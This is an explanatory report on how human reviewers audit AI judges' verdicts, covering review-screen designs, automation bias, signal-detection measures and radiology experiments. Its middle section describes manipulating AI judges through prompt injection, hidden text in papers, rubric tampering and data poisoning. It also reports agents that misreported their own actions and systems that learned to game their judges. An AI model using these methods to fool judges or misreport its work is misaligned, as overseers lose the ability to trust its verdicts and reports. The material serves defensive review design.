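# What human reviewers see when they check the judgments of AI evaluators

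## How a person checks an AI judge, and how to measure whether the check works

An AI judge is an AI model that grades, classifies or ranks an output or a case and reports a verdict. Most of the newer ones are large language models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists numerical scores, labels, rankings, preferences and written rationales as forms of verdict. AI developers use such judges to score other models' answers, filter data and monitor AI agents, and businesses use them to grade their staff's work. Radiologists work with comparable systems that mark suspicious areas on scans, and content moderators with ones that label posts as breaking the rules.

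AI judges sometimes reach wrong verdicts, either by mistake or because a person or the system under evaluation has steered them towards one. Organisations therefore often ask a human reviewer to check the verdicts and overturn the wrong ones. How well this works depends partly on the display, meaning what the review screen shows and in what order. Reviewers who see only the word "pass" can only agree or guess, while giving them the whole document lets them judge the case afresh but takes far more of their time.

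### From transcript to final decision

Customer-service centres already use this arrangement. Human quality checkers there typically audit less than 5 percent of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). An AI judge can grade every call, and its grades are not necessarily worse than a person's. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. The AI judge did better on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

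Suppose a company uses an AI judge to grade 10,000 customer-service transcripts a week against a written policy. One rule requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before discussing the account. People at the company check the judge's verdicts.

The pipeline starts with the source material, which is whatever the verdict is about and depends on. Here that is the transcript, the policy, and sometimes more. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined 3,120 episodes in which AI agents handled banking requests under conduct rules. In some of them, the agent carried out an action on the customer's account and told the customer that it had not. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, because only the log of executed actions showed that the agent had acted. If the company's policy covers what agents do as well as what they tell customers, the source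 material has to include a log of executed actions.

Next, the AI judge processes the transcript and the policy and returns a verdict, "pass" or "fail". The systems that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues studied also returned a confidence score from 0 to 100 and coaching notes for the agent. When the researchers changed details that should not matter, such as the agent's name or a note about past performance, 5.4 to 13.0 percent of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped, depending on the model. One verdict in each flipped pair must be wrong, but a reviewer at work sees only one of the two.

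Many systems then add an explanation, written by an AI to justify the verdict, such as "The agent read out the balance before asking for the membership number." The explanation may be accurate, or it may be a fluent justification of a wrong verdict.

Nobody at the company can read 10,000 transcripts a week, so someone has to choose which verdicts a person checks. They can take a random sample, or they can use AI to select cases. In Anthropic's testing tool Petri, AI judges score every test conversation and surface the most concerning ones for human review. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, sent people the cases on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of all 1,918 cases but on only 60.5 percent of the 280 that went to people. The selection method therefore affects how often reviewers see a wrong verdict, and even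 a well-designed review screen can't help them correct verdicts they are never shown.

Finally, the reviewer opens the case, looks at the screen and accepts or overturns the verdict. At the company, as in real contact centres, that decision can affect an agent's pay and promotion.

### A ladder of displays

One can rank review screens by how much of the case they let a reviewer check without relying on the AI's claims.

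The least informative display shows only the verdict, such as "Identity check: fail", perhaps with a confidence score of 87, so nothing on the screen gives the reviewer a reason to disagree.

At the next level, the screen also shows text written by the AI. This can be an explanation, which gives the AI's case for the verdict, or a summary, which replaces the transcript. In both cases, the reviewer reads the AI's account of the conversation and doesn't see what it leaves out.

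With excerpts, the reviewer reads the agent's actual words, such as the four lines around the identity check, although the AI may still have chosen those lines. Some designs, called evidence-only displays, omit the AI's verdict and reasoning and show only excerpts or search results.

The top rung is the full source material, which consists of the whole transcript, the policy and, where it matters, the action log. It gives the reviewer the most to check and takes the longest to read. The ladder ranks displays by what they contain, and a higher rung does not necessarily lead to better decisions. However, Jain and colleagues did find that the display changes which AI verdicts people accept.

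Real review screens often combine an AI's judgment with its explanation or the material it judged. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* describes how this works in Amazon Connect, contact-centre software from Amazon's cloud division. A manager presses a button beside a question on the evaluation form, and the software selects an answer and adds a justification with links to points in the transcript. The manager can change the answer. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions* (2026) describes extending AI evaluation to conversations with automated agents, with recordings and transcripts shown alongside the evaluation. Meridian Labs' software for reviewing AI test transcripts similarly shows an explanation with references that open the original messages.

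On such a screen, the full source material is one click away, but the reviewer may never open it. A description of the display therefore has to cover both what appears first and what the reviewer must click to see. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), by contrast, the people checking three AI judges saw the conversation and the grading rubric but not the verdict, and they gave their own label before it was compared with the judge's.

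### Automation bias and its two errors

When a reviewer has to click to see the transcript, the usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect information that contradicts it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes an older definition in which the automated cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, also distinguishes. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert.

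At the company, a reviewer makes the first error by upholding a "fail" against an agent who did confirm the customer's identity. The reviewer makes the second by accepting the AI judge's "pass" on a transcript with a real breach. If only the "fail" verdicts go to reviewers, they can't correct a wrong "pass", so the company should not conclude that the judge misses few breaches just because reviewers report none.

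Lyell and colleagues measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients, each with one drug on the list that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts in a third of the scenarios, missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one in another third, and gave no alerts in the rest. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49 percent of scenarios. This fell to 8 percent with correct alerts and rose to 78 percent with incorrect ones. The false alarms led students to leave out a safe medicine 64 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent without alerts. The students made these errors even though the researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, told them always to double-check, and given them easy access to a drug reference.

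*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two ways a person can fall for a system's wrong cue. In the weak form, the person does not consult contradicting evidence that is readily accessible. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. Showing the reviewer the transcript can remedy the weak form at most.

Automation bias is a human tendency, and an organisation can count its result, over-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that neither trust questionnaires nor rates of agreement with the AI can replace these counts, because a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will appear to rely on it appropriately by both measures.

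*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition of over-reliance, counting only cases where a person first reaches the right answer alone and then switches to the AI's wrong one. This isolates the AI's influence, but it requires a first answer, which most review screens don't record. When a reviewer at the company accepts a wrong verdict, they may have deferred to the AI, or they may have misread the policy and would have made the same mistake alone. The students who had no software to defer to still missed 49 percent of the dangerous drugs, which shows how common unaided errors can be.

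### Why overall accuracy misleads

Most verdicts of a working AI judge are right. In a manual audit of 2,880 AI-judge decisions for *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue systems, the auditors agreed with 94.0 percent of the decisions overall and 81.6 percent on the most subjective measure. Suppose the company's judge does much better and gets only 1 percent of the week's 10,000 verdicts wrong. A reviewer who approves every verdict without looking is then right 99 percent of the time but catches none of the 100 errors.

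Two separate rates show how well a reviewer tells wrong AI verdicts from correct ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI verdicts that the reviewer overturns. The false rejection rate is the share of correct AI verdicts that the reviewer overturns. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero on both, and one who overturns everything scores 100 percent on both, so a catch rate means little when reported alone. Calculating the catch rate separately for wrong "fails" and wrong "passes" also helps, because a reviewer may be good at clearing agents that were wrongly failed but poor at spotting breaches the AI missed.

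Measuring either rate requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, and a reviewer's disagreement with a verdict doesn't prove that it is wrong. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* reports that a human check agreed with one AI judge on 7 of 10 cases, and attributes the disagreement to the person misreading the rubric.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's catch rate can rise because the reviewer has become better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, or because the reviewer is overturning more verdicts of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception and memory, separates these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

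The theory assumes that each verdict gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, strong or weak. Wrong verdicts give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overturns a verdict when the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the catch rate and F for the false rejection rate, the formulas, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work, are:

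d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets have it built in. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject verdicts, and a negative c means that the reviewer rejects them readily.

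Suppose the company gives a reviewer 50 verdicts it knows are wrong and 50 it knows are right. The reviewer overturns 30 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. The z-values are 0.25 and −1.28. That makes d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and c = −½ (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51. This reviewer has real but limited skill and leans towards accepting verdicts.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the full week of 10,000 verdicts. The rates for the balanced and quick-to-reject reviewers come from a worked example about memory for faces in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science.

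| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong verdicts caught (of 100) | Right verdicts overturned (of 9,900) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | undefined |
| Reluctant to reject | 50% | 2% | 50 | 198 | 97.5% | about 2 | about 1 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 84 | 1,584 | 84.0% | about 2 | 0 |
| Quick to reject | 98% | 50% | 98 | 4,950 | 50.5% | about 2 | about −1 |

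The last three reviewers are equally good at telling correct judgments from incorrect ones and differ only in where they set the threshold. All three have lower overall accuracy than the reviewer who never looks at the judgments.

The best threshold depends on how common wrong verdicts are and how much each kind of mistake matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule that a reviewer should overturn a verdict when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by at least the ratio of right to wrong verdicts, multiplied by the stakes in a false rejection and divided by the stakes in a miss. At the company, the ratio of right to wrong verdicts is 99 to 1. If both mistakes matter equally, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should set c at about 2.3, and will then catch about 10 of the 100 wrong verdicts and overturn about 5 right ones. This threshold maximises accuracy,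 at 99.05 percent. If a missed error is 20 times as serious as a false rejection, the best c falls to about 0.8, and the same reviewer catches 58 wrong verdicts but overturns 356 right ones.

Measured d′ can be low even where the catch rate looks excellent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets of people deciding with AI advice. Among cases where a person had first reached the opposite answer from the AI, people rejected the advice 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. They also rejected it 66 percent of the time when it was right. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as the "hit", which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

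In a small test, a reviewer may catch every error or never overturn a right verdict, and z then becomes infinite. A common correction adds one half to the number of verdicts overturned in each group and one to the size of the group. It works poorly when the groups are very unequal. A person who approves all 10,000 verdicts gets a d′ of about 1.3, despite showing no ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. With equal groups the same person gets 0, which is a good reason to test reviewers on a set with a much larger share of wrong verdicts than the ordinary queue.

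d′ is the measure to watch when designing a screen. A banner urging caution may shift c and raise the catch rate, but false rejections will rise too. d′ rises only if the display shows information that differs between right and wrong verdicts and the reviewer uses it.

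## Which manipulated judgments each display can reveal

A designer can work out what a display must show by listing the ways the AI judge could go wrong and asking what a reviewer would have to see to notice each one. The list should include both honest mistakes and judgments manipulated through deliberate interference or optimisation against the judge. Manipulated judgments are harder to notice because whatever misled the judge may also have shaped its explanation, summary and choice of excerpts.

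### Ways to manipulate a judge

The most direct way to manipulate a judgment is to put text addressed to the judge in the material being judged, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart. At the company, an agent who knows that an AI grades the chats could type a line telling the grader to mark the identity check as passed.

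*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 works, reports high success rates for such attacks. In one study, they worked in 50 to 68 percent of attempts on open models, and in 27 to 44 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In another study, wording found by an optimisation method worked in 89 to 99 percent of attempts on four open models, compared with about 40 percent for the best hand-written text. Wording optimised on an open model also worked on GPT-4 in 79 percent of attempts, so an attacker doesn't need access to the judge.

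Those judges are much less capable than today's, but later tests suggest the same. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, added text meant to sway an AI reviewer to 50 rejected research papers and ran four AI peer-review systems on them. The text raised the average score from every system, by between 0.7 and 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. A separate model inferred these scores from the written reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, tested hidden instructions on frontier models before the 2026 round of ICML, a large machine-learning conference that they help to run. Most of the models followed the instructions more than 80 percent of the time. The instructions only asked for two harmless phrases in the review, so the test measured whether models obey hidden text, not whether it changes their verdicts.

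Other manipulations contain no command and instead exploit stylistic features that judges overrate, such as length or a confident tone. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing the scientific evidence. The rewriting succeeded in 75.1 percent of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Some of the reviewer's criticisms became weaker or disappeared, even though the limitations they described had not changed. A clearer paper may deserve a somewhat better score, so a rise does not by itself prove manipulation. However, AI reviewers can also be insensitive to substance. Wang and colleagues describe another experiment in which edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims had no significantly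 different effect on scores than harmless edits did.

A verdict can also be wrong because the judge looked only at the result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined AI agents handling simulated airline and retail customer service. The benchmark counts a task as successful if it ends in the right state, but 27 to 78 percent of the successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved a violation such as a false statement about company policy. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 agent runs with a perfect score. Cao and colleagues used an AI judge to find the violations, so their percentages are uncertain, and neither paper shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone. But an agent trained to earn a "pass" gets no reward for steps that the judge doesn't check.

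Cao and colleagues' method is also a useful guide to what the source material should include. They compare what the agent told the customer with the data it retrieved, the policy, and the actions it took. They also compare those actions with the policy. A reviewer can make these comparisons only if the screen shows all four items.

Sometimes the judge itself omits or misreports what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku, the judge with the largest shift, had a verdict shift rate of 71 percent on creative writing, yet its written reasons never mentioned the dates. A reviewer reading those reasons would have found only comments on the writing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) calls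 this pattern rationalization bias.

Nobody had tampered with those judges, but an attacker can. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, poisoning 1 percent of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's scores. An attacker can also edit the rubric, the written rules that the judge applies. In one experiment, subtle edits left the judge's performance on benchmark tests intact but cut its accuracy elsewhere by up to 27.9 percent. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics better than the originals, which suggests that reading a rubric is a poor way to find tampering.

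A system trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge even if nobody intends it to. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes judges that accepted a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases. One model learned to exploit this during training and ended up producing little besides such openings. Anyone who read its answers would have seen the problem at once. But a system could also learn subtler tricks, and training against human evaluators can teach it to exploit people's weaknesses too.

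### What each display contains

The table shows whether each display contains the information a reviewer needs to catch each manipulation. "Only if independent" means the display contains it only if whoever wrote the summary or chose the excerpts could not be affected by the manipulation, worked from the full source material, and included the relevant point.

| Manipulation | Verdict only | Explanation or summary | Excerpts | Full source material |
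|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that addresses the judge | Absent | Only if independent | Only if independent | Present, if it includes the text the judge received |
| Style that judges overrate | Absent | Only if independent | Only if independent | Present |
| Right result, but the process broke the rules | Absent | Only if independent | Only if independent | Present, if it includes the action log |
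| Judge omits a relevant fact | Absent | Only if independent | Only if independent | Present |
| Judge misreports a fact | Absent | Only if independent | Present, if they cover that fact | Present |
| Someone has altered the rubric | Absent | Only if independent | Only if independent | Present, if the reviewer also has the original policy |
| System trained against the judge | Absent | Only if independent | Only if independent | Present for the single case; the pattern shows only across many cases |

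The judge's explanation may happen to reveal a manipulation, for instance by repeating the injected command, but a designer can't rely on that. Excerpts expose misreporting better than explanations do. If the judge wrongly reports that the agent asked for the membership number first, a reviewer can find the error by reading the agent's actual words.

Using a second AI model to write the summary doesn't guarantee independence, because attacks often carry over from one model to another. A second model that reads the same injected text may write an equally misleading summary. Using several different models helps somewhat. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that committees of seven diverse models cut the success rate of injection attacks to between 10 and 19 percent. A summary by a person who has read the transcript and the log is safer, but that person has then done most of the reviewer's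 work.

### Why a summary adds no evidence

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why the source material does best in the table. Let T be the truth about a case, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity in time. Let S be the source material, and V anything the AI computes from it, whether a verdict, an explanation or a summary. If V depends on T only through S, then

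I(T; V) ≤ I(T; S)

Here I(T; V) is the mutual information between T and V, which measures in bits how much knowing V reduces uncertainty about T. In words, a verdict or summary computed from the source can't contain more information about the case than the source does.

Suppose that half of the company's transcripts contain a breach, and that reading a transcript always reveals whether it does. Each transcript then supplies 1 bit of information about whether there was a breach. A verdict that is right 90 percent of the time, for both breaches and clean transcripts, supplies about 0.53 bits. If an attacker makes the judge pass every transcript, the verdict supplies no information, but the transcript still supplies 1 bit. Showing the summary next to the complete transcript adds no evidence, since I(T; S, V) = I(T; S).

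A summary can be as useful to a reviewer as the source if it preserves every difference that matters to the verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) states this condition formally. Two versions of the source material may share a summary only if they require the same verdict on every output. "The agent verified the customer's identity" does not meet this condition, because it is true whether the agent checked before or after discussing the account, and the policy treats the two cases differently. A reviewer who sees only that sentence must give both cases the same verdict and will get one wrong.

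The argument has limits. It assumes that the AI judge draws only on the source, but the judge may also know something relevant from its training, such as the fact that a drug named in a document is no longer on sale. The reviewer can also learn something about the judge from its explanation, for example if it cites a rule that the policy doesn't contain. Most importantly, the inequality is about what a perfect reader could extract, and a person with two minutes may learn more from an honest summary than from forty pages of source material.

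### What AI judges miss without the source

Kumar and colleagues at Hosho measured how much the missing source matters by varying what an AI judge saw. No person read any of the verdicts, so the results show what a capable reader can do with each kind of material but are only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow it to determine the cost. This answer looked suitably cautious, and a judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The judge flagged the answer when it was also given the passages, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

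The pattern held on a larger set of answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. The best judge without the source documents scored 0.217, while a mid-tier judge with them scored 0.336. Paying for a better judge therefore did not make up for the missing documents, even though the most expensive of the three models costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

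On news summaries, a judge that could not see the original article flagged 93 percent of the wrong sentences but also 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged about 84 percent of the wrong sentences and 31 percent of the correct ones. Its ability to tell wrong sentences from correct ones, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, rose from about 0.6 to 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, and it found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the researchers had set in advance. This is encouraging for displays that use excerpts, though the judge had no part in choosing these sentences. When the researchers removed the three closest sentences and showed the judge the rest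 of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

An accurate reference summary can mislead a reviewer who treats its omissions as evidence that a claim is unsupported. Many evaluation pipelines already hold a reference answer, a known good output for the same task, that could be shown to whoever checks the verdict. On the news task, adding a correct human-written summary beside the article raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31 to 70 percent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries and treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even where the article supported it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Having the judge restate the source before deciding lowered accuracy on long documents from 70.0 to 66.5 percent, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

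These findings deserve some caution. Before running the experiments, the researchers set numerical targets for their predictions. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the target and 50 went in the expected direction, and most of the quantitative predictions derived from theory failed. The benefit of giving the judge the source also varied. On long documents, it raised the judge's accuracy only from 68.9 to 70.0 percent, and on some translations out of English, it made the judge worse at finding errors. The comparison between judges with and without the source is the most reliable finding, since it held for all three judges and did not depend on another AI model to score the results.

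### What the judge received and what a reader sees

The "full source material" for a document can have more than one raw form. A person sees a rendered page, while an AI judge often receives text that a program has extracted from the file, and that text can differ from what the page shows.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Their authors had used white or microscopic text to address AI systems that might review the paper. Some prompts only demanded a positive review, while others dictated which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* showed that selecting the white text with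 a cursor makes it visible, but few readers have a reason to do that. Lin regards 18 as a lower bound, because authors could insert such text for the review and remove it before making the paper public.

A human reviewer who checked an AI's review of such a paper against the printed page would not see the one line that explains the verdict. The human reviewer therefore needs both the page as a normal reader sees it and the input the judge received, which shows what else could have influenced the verdict.

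The judge may also have received less than the reader sees. One of the peer-review systems that Teo and colleagues tested cuts long papers short, so a person looking at the complete paper might assume the system had considered a section it never received. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that changed AI reviewers' scores through a paper's figures alone. A faithful record of the input therefore includes any images the judge received and marks where the text was cut off.

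Software can do part of the comparison. Lin recommends extracting the text from a file, running text recognition on an image of the rendered page, and comparing the two results. At the company, the review screen could show the chat as the customer saw it beside the exact text that went to the judge, and highlight anything that appears in only one. This would reveal a hidden command, but it would not flag a visible command or a flattering style.

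Finding hidden text also doesn't tell the reviewer who put it there. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, hid instructions in papers to catch human reviewers who were using AI against the rules. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document. He blamed the authors and initially rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second one. ICML forbids authors to inject prompts but does not penalise prompts that only detect AI use. To apply that rule, a reviewer needs to know who added the text and why, as well as its wording.

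Reviewers may miss the right information even when it is on the screen. The AI peer-review system that Teo and colleagues designed received each paper as both an image and text, which they think helped it spot the injected passage, but it did so in only 8 of 50 papers. People also miss things that are in plain view. ICML's organisers identified 795 reviews from people who had agreed not to use AI, partly because phrases the organisers had planted were still in the submitted text, where nothing marked them as suspicious. Even radiologists, whose job is to search images for signs of disease, can miss an abnormality on the screen.

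## Showing a verdict, a score or a mark: evidence from radiology

Radiology is a good field for testing simple displays because the reviewer can always see the source material. A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has the whole image whether or not an AI has commented on it. If the same radiologist reads the same image less accurately when it is shown with an AI's verdict, score or mark, missing evidence can't be the reason. The AI's output must have caused the drop in accuracy, unless the two readings also differed in some other way.

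Radiologists usually report sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that a reader clears. (Sensitivity here is a percentage, not d′.) On images where the AI missed a cancer, the reader's sensitivity is the catch rate for wrong "normal" verdicts. On images where the AI raised a false alarm, the reader's specificity is the catch rate for wrong "abnormal" verdicts.

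In several of these experiments, researchers made up wrong verdicts or altered an AI's real ones without telling the readers, who had no more warning than a reviewer would have of a manipulated judgment. But nobody tampered with the images, and no system had learned to produce cases that fool people, so the results are mainly evidence about unintentional errors.

### A wrong category or number

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next about a finding. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

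Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7 percent of the time when the system's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The corresponding rates were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too serious a category.

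These numbers do not measure how much the AI reduced accuracy. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without one, and some of those may have been harder than the rest. The very experienced group had only five members. The display also showed slightly more than a category, since a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), shows a heatmap that could be switched off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment as strong on its own terms but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, where the AI is real and its error rate differs.

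A number can mislead people in the same way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 trainee radiologists read written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", given as a percentage, and a short statement interpreting it. For each case, half the trainees saw a reasonable estimate and half saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3 percent with a wrong one. Senior trainees' results barely differed, at 90.7 and 89.3 percent.

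This experiment is closer to the customer-service example than most radiology studies are, because the trainees read text and could see all of it. The two versions of each case also differed only in what the AI added. However, each group had ten trainees and the only standard of truth was expert opinion, so the experiment can't show conclusively how far experience protects people.

Studies differ on how well experience protects readers from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3 percent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 percent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent as unremarkable both with and without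 it. In contrast, Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. An organisation can expect skilled reviewers to do better than novices, but it has to measure whether they do well enough.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

Wrong reassurance can do more damage than a false alarm. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100, but displayed only those that scored 10 or more. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

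On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. On the false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The AI had opposite effects on the two types of case, but someone who saw only the results with the AI would conclude that both types of error were equally dangerous, because the readers caught 39 percent of each. To find out how a display affects reviewers, an organisation needs to know how they judge the same cases without it.

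Low scores may explain why false alarms can make readers more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone. With the AI on, they saw three marked regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers still marked anything. Taib and colleagues count such marks as false alarms because the AI displayed them, but a reader who knows that the scale runs to 100 may find a 10 or a 35 reassuring.

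Another possibility is that the readers became more reluctant to call women back for further tests, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI had marked. All the readers worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second, so the design can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of having done the test before.

The eye tracking weakly supports the idea that the AI changed how readers searched. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. The drop is about 6 percent, and it would be surprising if that alone caused readers to miss so many more cancers. Hall also notes that the test used one company's software and that the readers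 had little previous experience with AI support. Nearly half of the AI's outputs were wrong, far more than anyone would expect in a clinic.

A larger Swedish experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read the mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 without, first without AI and later with a commercial system that gave a positive or negative verdict and marked the image. With the AI, they found 284 cancers instead of 307 but recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124.

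If recalling a woman with cancer counts as a hit, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75 and c rose from about −0.2 to 0.2. The radiologists became better at telling cancers from healthy cases but also less willing to recall anyone, and the second change was large enough that they recalled fewer of the women with cancer. Part of the reason may be that the AI was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, while half of the women in the experiment had it.

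AI support can also improve accuracy without an evident loss of sensitivity. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested 12 breast radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AI placed each examination in a risk category and marked suspicious regions with scores from 1 to 100. The main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case. It rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 percent, but either change could be due to chance. Reading time hardly changed.

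With the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5 percent of its area instead of 11.1 percent) but spent longer on the regions that contained a lesion (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted them to look more carefully.

If readers search where the AI points, they will do better when it points to the cancer and worse when it doesn't, so their average accuracy will depend largely on how often the AI is right. This could explain both Gommers and colleagues' gain and Taib and colleagues' loss. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' test. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. If sensitivity on the other 90% of cancers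 rises by only 4 points, that adds 3.6 points. Overall sensitivity then rises by 0.4 points, and the display looks like a slight improvement.

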